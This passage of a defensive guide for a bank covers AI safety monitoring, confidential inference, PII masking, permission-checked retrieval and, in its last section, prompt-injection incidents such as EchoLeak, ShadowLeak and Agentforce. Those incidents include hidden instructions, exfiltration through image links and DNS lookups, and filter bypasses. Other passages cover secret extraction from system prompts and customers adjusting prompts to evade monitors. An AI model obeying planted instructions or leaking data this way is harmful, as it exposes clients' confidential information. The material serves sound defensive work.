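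| What a flag contains | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | A full alert for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who receives it | The customer | The customer and OpenAI |
| Who acts | The customer investigates; Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

The two-year exception for flagged text in Anthropic's documentation does not mention EFS, so it is unclear whether the exception applies to EFS. The exception is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies and that its staff cannot review the content. It may be left over from the older arrangement, but a customer should have its contract specify whether it applies.

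### Evidence about what the software does

Monitoring software has to decrypt prompts before it can compare them. Customer-managed keys let the bank cut off access and see a log of when the software used the key, but the log does not show what happened to the text afterwards. If an engineer at the developer changed the software to save a copy, the bank might never find out. For now, the bank relies mainly on the developer's internal controls to prevent this.

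Confidential computing could provide better evidence. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally works on unencrypted data, which the machine's administrators may be able to see. In confidential computing, the processor keeps the program and its data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated, encrypted area of memory that the operating system and administrators cannot read.

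The bank also needs to know which program is running inside. It can find out through remote attestation, which in a typical design works like this:

1. As the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The bank's software checks the signature, which shows that the hardware is genuine, and compares the hash with that of a version the bank has approved.
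4. If both checks succeed, the bank's software sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the isolated program can open it.

A similar check can protect the developer's model when it runs on someone else's machines. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the server receives the key to the model only after attestation succeeds, and decrypts the model only inside the isolated memory. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security research company Pattern Labs, treats keeping the customer's data confidential and keeping the model confidential as separate goals.

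OpenAI is testing this approach in a product called Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun to use it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that prompts and answers stay encrypted while the model processes them in isolated hardware, so in theory OpenAI's engineers cannot read them. OpenAI is still adding computing capacity for a wider release and has given no date. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the product is in alpha, has no published price, and is half of a package called Private Intelligence. The other half is zero data retention with PSP.

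The isolation has to cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's work, as well as the main processor. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that does this on Intel and Nvidia hardware. Its attestation checks increased the GPU's processing time per request by less than 10%. That figure excludes the cost of the secure hardware itself, and the test used Llama-3 8B, which is tiny by current standards. The result suggests that attestation itself need not slow requests much, but it is weak evidence of what Private Inference will cost on a frontier model spread across many GPUs.

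### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation can show that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, but not that the program is safe. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of companies selling private inference, found that one of RedPill's services started from development software that gave the operator remote access. The hardware's measurements included the software that granted this access, so a customer's check could succeed with the back door in place. The review concluded that no customer-side check could fix this.

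Somebody therefore has to read the code behind the hash and reread it after every update. The same review rated another provider, NEAR AI, more highly when customers used it with a particular client program. NEAR AI records each software change publicly, and the client does not connect after a change until someone has reviewed the change.

That rule would be awkward for a safety monitor, because the developer wants to update its detection within hours of a new jailbreak appearing, but a bank might take weeks to approve new code. If the bank accepts every update automatically, attestation shows only that the running code is whatever the developer released. A tamper-proof public record of versions, which *OpenPcc* includes, seems a reasonable compromise. The developer could update quickly, and an auditor could later establish which version was running on a given day.

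*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that customers must also trust the chip manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. Monitoring needs particular attention because it is meant to send information out of a private system. If Private Inference sealed the model perfectly but PSP ran on ordinary servers, an engineer who wanted the customer's text could try to get it from the monitor instead.

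OpenAI's preview does not mention attestation for PSP, nor does Anthropic's announcement mention it for EFS. OpenAI is at least considering it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to the text. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges, so OpenAI does not regard the design as finished.

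### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about 95 of 10,095 flags are real. The chance that any given flag is real is

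(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0094,

or slightly less than 1%.

Catching every harmful request would add only five correct flags. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but even at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, only about 1.9% of flags would be correct. Anthropic's experimental weapons classifiers refused ordinary traffic at that rate. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

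A second automated check could get much closer to that. If it kept 95% of the real flags and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false flags would remain. This works only if the second check does not repeat the mistakes of the first. Both checks might wrongly flag a harmless report about a software flaw because it resembles preparation for an attack.

Grouping flags by account helps too. Suppose 5,000 people each sent 2,000 of those requests, and two of them sent all the harmful ones. If false alarms were random, an innocent person would have about two flags and each attacker nearly 50. False alarms are not random, though, and the bank's penetration testers might also have 50 each because their job is to do what attackers do. To clear those flags, someone has to know that the testers had permission, which better statistics would not show.

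Neither company appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates for its cross-request monitoring. The 0.1% in this example is only an illustration, and the real rate might be much higher or lower.

### Who can review the flags

If a person spent five minutes on each of the 10,095 flags, the work would take about 840 hours. Under Anthropic's standard 30-day rule, its approved reviewers can open flagged text, so they could do some of this work. EFS with fully automated review leaves the work to customers, as PSP does.

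The work becomes manageable when it is divided among customers. The bank sends 10,000 prompts a day, so at the same rate it would get about ten false alarms daily, which would take less than an hour to review. The greater danger is that reviewers get bored. If the bank had one real case a year among roughly 3,650 false ones, they might well be closing alerts without reading them by the time it arrived. A manager could guard against this by planting a simulated attack every few weeks and checking whether the team notices.

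Many regulated firms want their own staff to review flagged activity. A bank's staff are also better placed than the developer's to judge whether the activity is misuse, because they can ask a colleague what she was doing or check whether a penetration test was due that day.

OpenAI cannot distinguish an authorised tester from a thief using only a category and a severity rating. Suppose it receives a signal for "exploit development, high severity" from a bank's account. The signal could have come from an authorised tester's work or from a thief using the bank's API key. Both could send the same requests, and the severity rating probably reflects how much harm the work could do, which is the same in each case. If OpenAI suspends the account, it might cut off the bank's security team in the middle of an emergency, but waiting could give a thief another day.

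The bank can appeal, but the most direct proof of its innocence is the text it adopted PSP to keep private. It could offer other evidence, such as the signed authorisation for the test and the tester's name. OpenAI's preview does not explain whether OpenAI would accept this evidence or how many signals it needs before acting. It would be reasonable for OpenAI to call the customer's security team before suspending anyone, except in the most dangerous categories.

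### When the customer is the wrongdoer

A dishonest customer is a harder problem for EFS. If a company is using Claude to attack its competitors, the attackers learn from a Safety Case that the software has flagged them. They could ignore it, or adjust their prompts until the flags stop. Since the data is in their own account, they might also delete some before the software analyses it, unless Anthropic checks for gaps. An honest company can have a similar problem if the employee who receives the flags is misusing the model.

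Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations, which should exclude most criminals. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems should still apply, as they do under temporary zero retention. But the classifiers check requests one at a time, so they can miss the attacks that EFS is meant to catch. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for investigating a Safety Case and no penalty for ignoring one.

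PSP deals with this better, because OpenAI can act on the signal whatever the customer does, but it also carries a greater risk of punishing innocent customers. A sensible compromise would be for Anthropic to learn only that a severe case exists and whether the customer has closed it. If a case stayed open for a week, Anthropic could ask questions without seeing any content.

Shifting work to customers is easier to defend, at least for large ones. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including major banks that already monitor their own staff for misconduct. A clinic with one IT manager would find the same duty much harder. Anthropic's announcement offers no review service for such customers. The clinic could pay an outside security firm for the review, but that firm would see the patient data, and the clinic would need a contract with it as well.

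Customers also know only the broad detection categories, such as stolen credentials, and cannot inspect the precise rules that produce a flag. Secrecy makes the rules harder to evade, but it also weakens the promise of a limited signal. If PSP had 20 categories and five levels of severity, each signal could carry less than seven bits, far too little to contain a client's file. But if a rule looked for the name of a takeover target, a single flag would reveal that the bank was working on the deal. Nothing suggests that either company would write such a rule, but customers cannot confirm that none exists.

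An independent auditor could inspect the rules under a confidentiality agreement and report publicly whether they cover only serious misuse. Neither company offers this in its announcement. The auditor could also measure how often the monitor is wrong, which customers can judge only from their own experience. That experience may not improve the system much, because neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers are allowed to use EFS data to train classifiers. This protects privacy, but the same harmless report could cause a false alarm every month unless the bank chooses to tell Anthropic about it.

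### What to verify before relying on the system

The bank should settle these points in writing before it moves client work to either system.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who operates the monitoring software? | The company's name in the contract; for the lending assistant, AWS |
| Can anyone outside the bank read flagged text? | The setting that turns off human review, and a clause that settles whether the two-year exception applies |
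| How much history does the software compare? | The length of the window, and the shortest time the bank must keep its data |
| Can the bank investigate a flag? | A sample alert with enough detail to find the conversations behind it |
| What do the developer and the cloud provider learn? | A list of every field they receive, including account names and times |
| How often is the monitor wrong? | Detection and false-alarm rates on work like the bank's, including security testing |
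| What can happen after a flag? | Rules for suspending an account, a contact who answers at night, and a way to appeal without sending client data |
| What happens if the bank withdraws its key? | A trial in a test workspace that shows what stops working and how soon |
| Does attestation cover the monitor as well as the model? | Hashes of both programs, a public record of versions and an independent review of the code |

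The bank should also run a practice case. After getting AWS's agreement, a member of staff could use a dedicated account to send a series of requests that together resemble an attack. The bank would learn whether an alert arrives, how long it takes and whether the night shift knows how to respond. Without that agreement, the exercise could look like misuse and lead AWS to suspend the account.

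## Limiting the client data that reaches the model

Client data that never leaves the bank can't end up in a developer's logs or a safety alert, so the bank gains a lot by sending less text. It should first classify its data and decide which classes the model may receive, then mask identifiers, apply each employee's permissions to document search, keep each client's data separate, and finally set a deletion date for its own logs.

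### Deciding what the assistant needs

A bank probably labels its documents already, but software has to be able to read those labels to filter by them. AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations* describes storing the label in a small file beside each document, so that the search tool can leave out everything marked "highly confidential".

A single label for a whole document is often too coarse, because a loan file contains some information the assistant needs and some it doesn't. The loan officer asked for a summary and a note about new repayment dates, so the bank might sort the file's contents like this.

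| Item in the client's file | Does the task need it? | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Loan terms and repayment dates | Yes | Sends them |
| Finance director's name and email address | Only in the finished note | Masks them, then puts them back |
| Account numbers and passport details | No | Removes them |
| The credit committee's doubts about the client | No | Keeps them out of this search |
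| Passwords and API keys | No | Deletes them from the file and issues new ones |

The loan officer is allowed to read the committee's doubts, so a permission check would not keep them from the model when it writes to the finance director, who is not allowed to read them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting document search, points out that blocking unauthorised retrieval does nothing about text the user is allowed to see. When the assistant drafts a letter, the bank should limit the search to documents it would be willing to show the recipient.

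The label should come from the document, because guessing the topic from an employee's question is unreliable. The survey cites a confidentiality filter that caught fewer of the relevant items, about 74%, when users left the project's name out of the question. Loan officers routinely leave out names in the same way when they type "the client".

Client data also turns up in places that people may not think of as documents. Anthropic lets eligible US health customers put patient data in messages, attached files and file names, but not in support tickets or in the templates that set the format of an answer. It caches those templates separately, without the same protection. A policy that covered only prompts would not stop a programmer from listing clients' names as permitted values in a template.

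### Masking names and numbers

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data in text. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the bank can mask the personal data in a document before any of the text leaves its own computers.

The filter reads a text in one pass and scores every token against 33 labels. One label means "not personal", and each of the other 32 combines a category with a position. The eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The four positions are the beginning, middle or end of an item, or a whole item in one token. A decoding step then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, ruling out invalid ones, such as an item that ends without having begun. The software replaces each item with the name of its category.

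OpenAI illustrates this with an email from Maya Chen to Jordan, in which both names are replaced by the same "private person" placeholder. A model that received several such emails could not match promises to the people who made them. The bank would do better to number the placeholders, keep the list of real names on its own servers and restore the names in the model's answer. Because the bank can reverse the masking, the masked text is still personal data for the bank under the GDPR.

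In OpenAI's tests on a large set of synthetic multilingual text, the filter caught 98% of the personal data (recall), and 94% of the tokens it marked were personal data (precision). In software code, it caught 96.5% of passwords and keys, but a quarter of what it marked was harmless.

The filter relies heavily on clues in the nearby text. In short English sentences, it caught 86% of the personal data when the clue came first ("my home landline number is..."), 71% when the clue came afterwards, and 58% when there was no clue. It caught 21% of street addresses that had no clue. Loan files are full of bare numbers in tables, where the clue may be a column heading on the previous page.

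Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 sets of text and found recall of only 49% on English financial documents, compared with OpenAI's figure of 98%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted tokens, while Uppala counted an item only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so a half-masked account number was a miss. The filter also missed details that fit none of its eight categories, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits. The 49% probably understates how much text the filter masks, but it is still a better warning to a bank than the 98%.

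The evidence on non-Latin alphabets conflicts. Uppala reports that the filter failed almost completely on Farsi and Ukrainian, while OpenAI's own tests found recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. Uppala took the Farsi and Ukrainian material from a general name-recognition test, but OpenAI trained the filter to distinguish private information from public, so the test may have counted public names that the filter correctly ignored as misses. A bank with clients in Kyiv would have to run its own test.

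Training the filter on the bank's own documents should help. OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of the training examples and raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96% on medical and legal questions. In Uppala's financial test, 500 labelled examples were enough for XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, to overtake the filter without fine-tuning. However, Uppala scored the older model more leniently, accepting partial overlaps.

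Fine-tuning may still leave a large gap, because the filter looks for private individuals and the bank's clients are companies. The name of a takeover target fits none of the eight categories, so the bank also needs its own list of client names and deal code names to search for.

### What masking leaves behind

Suppose a filter has 97% recall and the bank's files contain 10,000 identifiers. The number it misses is

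10,000 × (1 − 0.97) = 300.

The 97% that OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter is its F1 score on a corrected version of the test. Out of 10,000 identifiers, Privacy Filter's 98% recall would leave about 200 exposed, and Uppala's 49% recall would leave 5,100.

If those 10,000 identifiers were spread evenly over 500 files, each file would have 20. The chance that the filter caught all 20 would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so roughly 230 files would still contain at least one identifier. This assumes that the misses are random, which they probably aren't, because OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials. Fewer files would then have a miss, but the same clients might be exposed every time.

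Perfect masking would not make the text anonymous either. After masking, OpenAI's sample email still has its subject line and a reference to a product launch in the second-quarter rollout, and a colleague might recognise it from those. If a loan file said that the finance director of the town's only shipyard asked to delay repayments after the August fire, anyone in the town would know who it meant, even without a name.

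OpenAI says that the filter is not an anonymisation tool and advises extra caution in financial work. The bank could also make the remaining details vaguer, replacing the shipyard with "a manufacturer" and August with "last summer", but then the assistant could not write an accurate letter. Masking suits bulk work better, such as sorting thousands of complaints by topic. In either case, the bank should still treat the masked text as confidential.

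### Checking permissions before the model sees the text

AWS advises customers to assume that a model could show the user anything in its prompt, so they have to check the user's permissions before adding data to it. In AWS's example, an employee asks about the status of his project, and the search finds passages about Project A and Project C, but he is only allowed to read those about Project A.

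1. Bob signs in, and the application obtains temporary credentials in his name.
2. It uses them to ask the storage system which folders Bob may read.
3. The search returns passages, each with the location of its source file.
4. The application compares those locations with Bob's folders, drops Project C and sends only Project A to the model.

The storage system holds the current permissions. A search index that keeps its own copy of them updates that copy only periodically, so its copy can be out of date. An employee who left a deal team at noon might still find the team's documents through the index that afternoon. AWS's method shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because the application can reuse a user's list of folders until the user's session expires.

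*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) measured what happens without such a check, using information an assistant had stored from earlier work. Unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts. When the software applied permissions before ranking the results, none of 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden item. The restricted search also found more of what the user was entitled to see, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

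The remaining risk is less clear when software searches first and checks permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work by Namboothiri in which this order still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* tested a filter of this kind and found no forbidden items in the prompt. The two results may reflect exposure at different points, since a passage can reach the search software, and perhaps its error logs, without reaching the model.

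Checking afterwards can also leave the model with no passages. If the search fetches 20 passages and all belong to other clients, the filter removes them all, even if a useful passage ranked twenty-first. This never happened in the *Audience-Bound* test, which used only eight distracting items, but it could at a bank with thousands of loan agreements in nearly identical language. The bank should filter before ranking, then check the few passages it selects against the storage system.

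### Why an instruction cannot keep a secret

A model may not follow a system prompt instruction such as "never show merger files to anyone outside the deal team", although writing one is easier than limiting the data that reaches the model. A clever question or a hostile instruction hidden in a document can cause the model to ignore it.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, advises against treating a system prompt as a secret or a security control. It gives the example of a banking chatbot whose instructions include a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the limit gains little if the payment system enforces it, but if only the chatbot does, a customer who jailbreaks the chatbot can exceed the limit.

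Anthropic does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and publishes its own, so a customer should write its system prompt as if every user will read it. The prompt can include the lending assistant's job description, but not a database password or the name of an unannounced deal. Ordinary software should hold the password and connect to the database, so that the model never receives the password.

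Secrets are not much safer with other developers' models. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave models a random code with instructions never to reveal it, then had an AI agent, guided by a researcher, try to extract it. The agent succeeded at least once with 296 of 363 models. This doesn't show how often each model would leak the code, and the test didn't use client files, but a single leak is enough to compromise a password. Models can also leak secrets they refuse to state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) worked out 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary replies in their most successful test, although the model refused every direct request.

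Models are getting better at applying access rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found that models that leaked less also refused legitimate requests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) gave models, including Astra and a version of Claude Opus, a checklist of what to verify, and they got between 97.2% and 100% of the restricted tasks right. Without the checklist, they often opened documents without first noticing that they were restricted.

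An error rate of 2.8% is good enough for a second layer of protection but not for the only one. If all of the bank's 10,000 daily requests needed such a decision, 280 decisions a day would be wrong. A permission check in ordinary software gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read the rule.

### Keeping clients apart

Search tools rank passages by how closely they match a question, and two shipping companies' loan agreements can match equally well. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), search without permission checks leaked data between tenants (separate groups that share a system) in 98% to 100% of tests.

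The bank could build a separate index for each client, but that would be expensive, and a manager who oversees forty clients would need to search forty indexes. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* addresses the same problem inside a company, where each department's data must be kept separate, executives need access to data from several departments, and the company wants to avoid duplicating infrastructure.

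A shared index is safer when the database applies the filter than when the application does. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries and found leaks in 0.2% of them when the application did the filtering, and none when the database did. At the bank's volume, 0.2% would mean 20 leaks a day, but the figure depends on the programming mistakes included in the simulation and doesn't predict the rate in a real system. The database's advantage is easier to rely on than the figure, because a database can apply its rule to every query, while a programmer who writes a new search screen can forget to add the filter.

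The bank could reasonably use a shared index with database filtering for ordinary loans and separate indexes for takeover work, where one mistake could be a crime. The application should also start a new conversation whenever the loan officer changes client, because otherwise the first client's passages may still be in the prompt when the model writes to the second.

### Setting a deletion date for the bank's own logs

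After a few months, the assistant's logs amount to a second copy of many client files without the originals' access permissions, so an engineer investigating a slow reply could open a client's merger plan.

It helps to store the text of prompts and answers separately from the record of who asked, when, and which documents the search returned. That record contains little client data and is useful for years, while the text needs tighter access and earlier deletion. A month seems a sensible minimum for keeping the text, since the ShinyHunters attack with a stolen key ran for about three weeks. OpenAI lists cleaning up logs among Privacy Filter's intended uses, and the bank could keep a masked version after deleting the original.

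Default settings can undo the bank's efforts to limit client data. For companies whose staff use its Claude Code and Cowork apps, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on users' machines for six years, unless the company sets a shorter period or zero retention applies. Transcripts of Cowork sessions run in the cloud have no default retention limit. If the bank exports records to an outside monitoring service, that service's retention rules apply to them.

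### What zero data retention does not cover

Zero data retention covers only some of a developer's features. Under Anthropic's health-data arrangement, a request that uses an uncovered feature gets an error, with a few exceptions. Under zero retention, Anthropic's API accepts such a request and keeps the data for as long as that feature normally does. The bank would be wise to route all requests through its own software, which would reject any that use uncovered features.

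The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of requests | Not covered; kept for 29 days | Not covered; kept until deleted |
| Uploaded files | Not covered; kept until deleted or expired | Not covered; kept until deleted or expired |
| Agents that the developer hosts | Not covered; transcripts kept until deleted | Not covered; kept until deleted |
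| Running code on the developer's machines | Not covered; kept for up to 30 days | Covered with limits; temporary files last until the session's container expires or the customer deletes it |
| Outside tools connected through MCP, a common standard | Not covered | The tool's operator sets its own retention |

OpenAI's hosted document search needs particular care because zero retention doesn't cover the "vector store" to which customers upload their documents. OpenAI keeps the contents until the customer deletes them, and then takes another 30 days to remove them from its servers. A bank that uploaded its client files there would be storing far more data with OpenAI than its prompts contained.

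Whether the agreement covers client data also depends on which interface an employee uses. Anthropic excludes its Console, where programmers try out prompts, the chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans, and Claude for Excel. If a programmer pastes a real loan file into the Console to find out why a summary went wrong, the agreement does not cover that use of the file, even though it covers the finished application.

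Both companies make legal and safety exceptions, but OpenAI has also reserved a right that its August commitment did not mention: it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. In a milder version, OpenAI keeps the content encrypted on its own infrastructure and rules out human review unless the law requires it. Customers should ask how much notice they would get, because they might need that time to move their most sensitive work to another model.

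Anthropic's list applies to any team at the bank with its own Anthropic account, but not to the lending assistant, whose data AWS handles.

### How staff expose data by accident

An employee can expose client data without breaking any rule. For example, someone may have saved a salary list years ago in a folder that the whole company can open, and nobody noticed because they didn't know where to look. An assistant that searches by meaning will find the list when an employee asks what a manager earns, and the permission check will pass because every employee has access to the folder.

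AWS's example carries this kind of risk. The marketing team can read everything in the projects folder, which includes a review of staff pay, and only the "highly confidential" label keeps that file out of the team's results. If its creator had forgotten the label, the team could have read it. The experiments on unrestricted search suggest how readily an assistant would surface such files, though they don't show how often real companies overshare them. Before connecting a folder, the bank should list the files that everyone can open, then ask the assistant about sensitive subjects from an ordinary employee's account.

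Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, warns that employees without a convenient approved AI tool can end up putting customer data into personal or unapproved ones. Willing gives no figures, and a company would struggle to produce any because its logs do not record what someone types into a personal account at home. The risk is still plausible, and the consequences are worse than those of most mistakes inside the approved system, because the data skips the masking and the permission check and goes to a consumer service that neither developer's zero-retention terms cover.

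Blocking popular chatbots on office computers helps, but employees can still use them on their phones. The bank will probably do more to discourage this by making its own assistant quick to open and good at the jobs employees want done. The need to keep the assistant useful also limits how strict the earlier steps can be. If masking is so heavy that the assistant can't write a usable letter, a loan officer with a deadline may paste the original into another chatbot.

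## Protecting client data from prompt injection

Even after the bank limits its prompts to what each task needs, the lending assistant has to read text that outsiders wrote. A client's file contains the client's emails and valuations, invoices and letters from other firms. Any of these could include an instruction meant for the model.

### Why resisting jailbreaks is not enough

Suppose a borrower emails a loan officer and includes a hidden line of white text asking the officer's AI assistant to send the latest loan agreement to an address at another company. Loan officers forward agreements every day, and an assistant that refused to help would be useless. This request is wrong only because it came from the borrower instead of the loan officer. Training a model to refuse help with weapons would not prevent this, and a safety classifier would pass the request as routine office work.

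The model struggles to tell the two sources apart because the application joins the bank's standing instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved documents into a single text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers train their models to prioritize the customer's instructions and the user's requests over anything in a document, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. But the model learns this ranking from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. A document can still steer the model if it looks like an official notice or presents the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task.

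*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep to the ranking by giving the attacker harmless goals. In one of its 100 scenarios, a user books a chemistry tutor, and the booking system's reply contains text meant to make the model record somebody's blood pressure. A model might refuse to steal passwords because it recognises theft, yet still record the blood pressure. This kind of test suits a bank because most ways of leaking a client's file look just as ordinary.

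### Three conditions for stealing data

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data through an AI system that can access private data, read text an attacker could have written, and send data out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft, although the attacker may still be able to mislead the user.

An assistant that cannot send email can still leak client data if it can open a web page or display a picture, because the address of the page or picture can contain the stolen text. Whoever runs the website can then read the text in its logs. The lending assistant appears to meet only two of the conditions, since the loan officer sends every message herself. But if the window where she reads the drafts loads pictures from the internet, the assistant also meets the third, a way to send data out, and the text can leak as soon as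 a draft appears, before she has reviewed it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts.

The attack began when an outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. It contained instructions for Copilot, but the researchers had worded them as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the planted instructions and put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the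 attacker.

Microsoft had two more defences at that point. One filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed the format the researchers used. A browser rule blocked unapproved websites, but the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service.

The employee did not have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken picture. Any email or file that Copilot could retrieve for that person was at risk. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while it scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

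Only Microsoft could repair the filters and the browser rule, and it did so on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the researchers' report. Customers had nothing to install and learned of the flaw in June. Before then, they could have limited the damage by restricting which files each employee could open, but they could not have prevented the leak. Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack fails if Copilot never uses outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict this only with its patches.

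Microsoft had also been warned about this kind of attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As with EchoLeak, an email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, though the employee had to click the link. Given that history, customers seem to bear little responsibility for EchoLeak.

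A similar flaw in ChatGPT, ShadowLeak, made the theft harder for a customer to detect. OpenAI's research agent could read a user's Gmail and browse the web from OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data never passed through the customer's network. A bank that monitors only its own internet traffic would miss such a leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Incidents where customers share the fault

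In 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that many companies put a Salesforce form on their public websites, and whatever a stranger types into it goes straight into their customer records. An attacker could type an instruction into the form. When an agent later processed the record, it looked up other companies' names and deal sizes and sent them out through the internet's system for looking up website names. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

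Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an earlier attack, from September 2025, that used the same form and sent the data out through a picture. Salesforce responded by restricting the websites that its agents could link to. The 2026 attack got round that restriction, which only Salesforce could repair. But Zenity also pointed out that the attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. A company made the possible loss much larger than necessary if it let an agent that handled strangers' enquiries search every account.

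Even a careful customer can lose data if the vendor's control fails. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows an attack on Rovo, an AI agent for workplace software, that bypassed the setting organisations use to control its web searches and sent support tickets and internal documents to the attacker.

Fault is harder to assign for Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Claude to other programs on a user's computer. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described how an attacker could take over the computer with a single calendar entry. A user asks Claude to "take care of" the calendar, Claude reads an instruction in the entry, and another extension runs the attacker's code. According to The Decoder, the flaw received the maximum severity score, and Anthropic has no plans to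 fix it.

Anthropic seems to bear the larger share of the responsibility, though it can reasonably argue that the user chose to install both extensions. The extensions come from Anthropic's own marketplace and run with full access to the computer and no isolation. Users can't change that, and few would expect a calendar reader to expose the whole machine.

Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the reports describes a real theft. That is some comfort, but it may not last. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

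### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This works very well against fixed attacks, which are texts written in advance, but much less well against an adaptive attacker, who revises the text after seeing how the system reacts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. One of them, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to resist injection. Fixed attacks had succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the team's adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue from older work on image recognition that training helps more when the attacks used in it adapt to the model.

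Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did, so a bank cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest.

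By autumn 2026, developers' own reports showed even better results. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the company's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In that report, attacks carried over from Gray Swan, the competition's organiser, succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

Kurakin and colleagues then attacked Argon with a copy of itself. They ran 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts, with up to 320 tries for each scenario. The agents broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 by the end. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download) each failed in 99. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Argon resisted them in all or nearly all scenarios for 150 tries. Testing with last year's attackers can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

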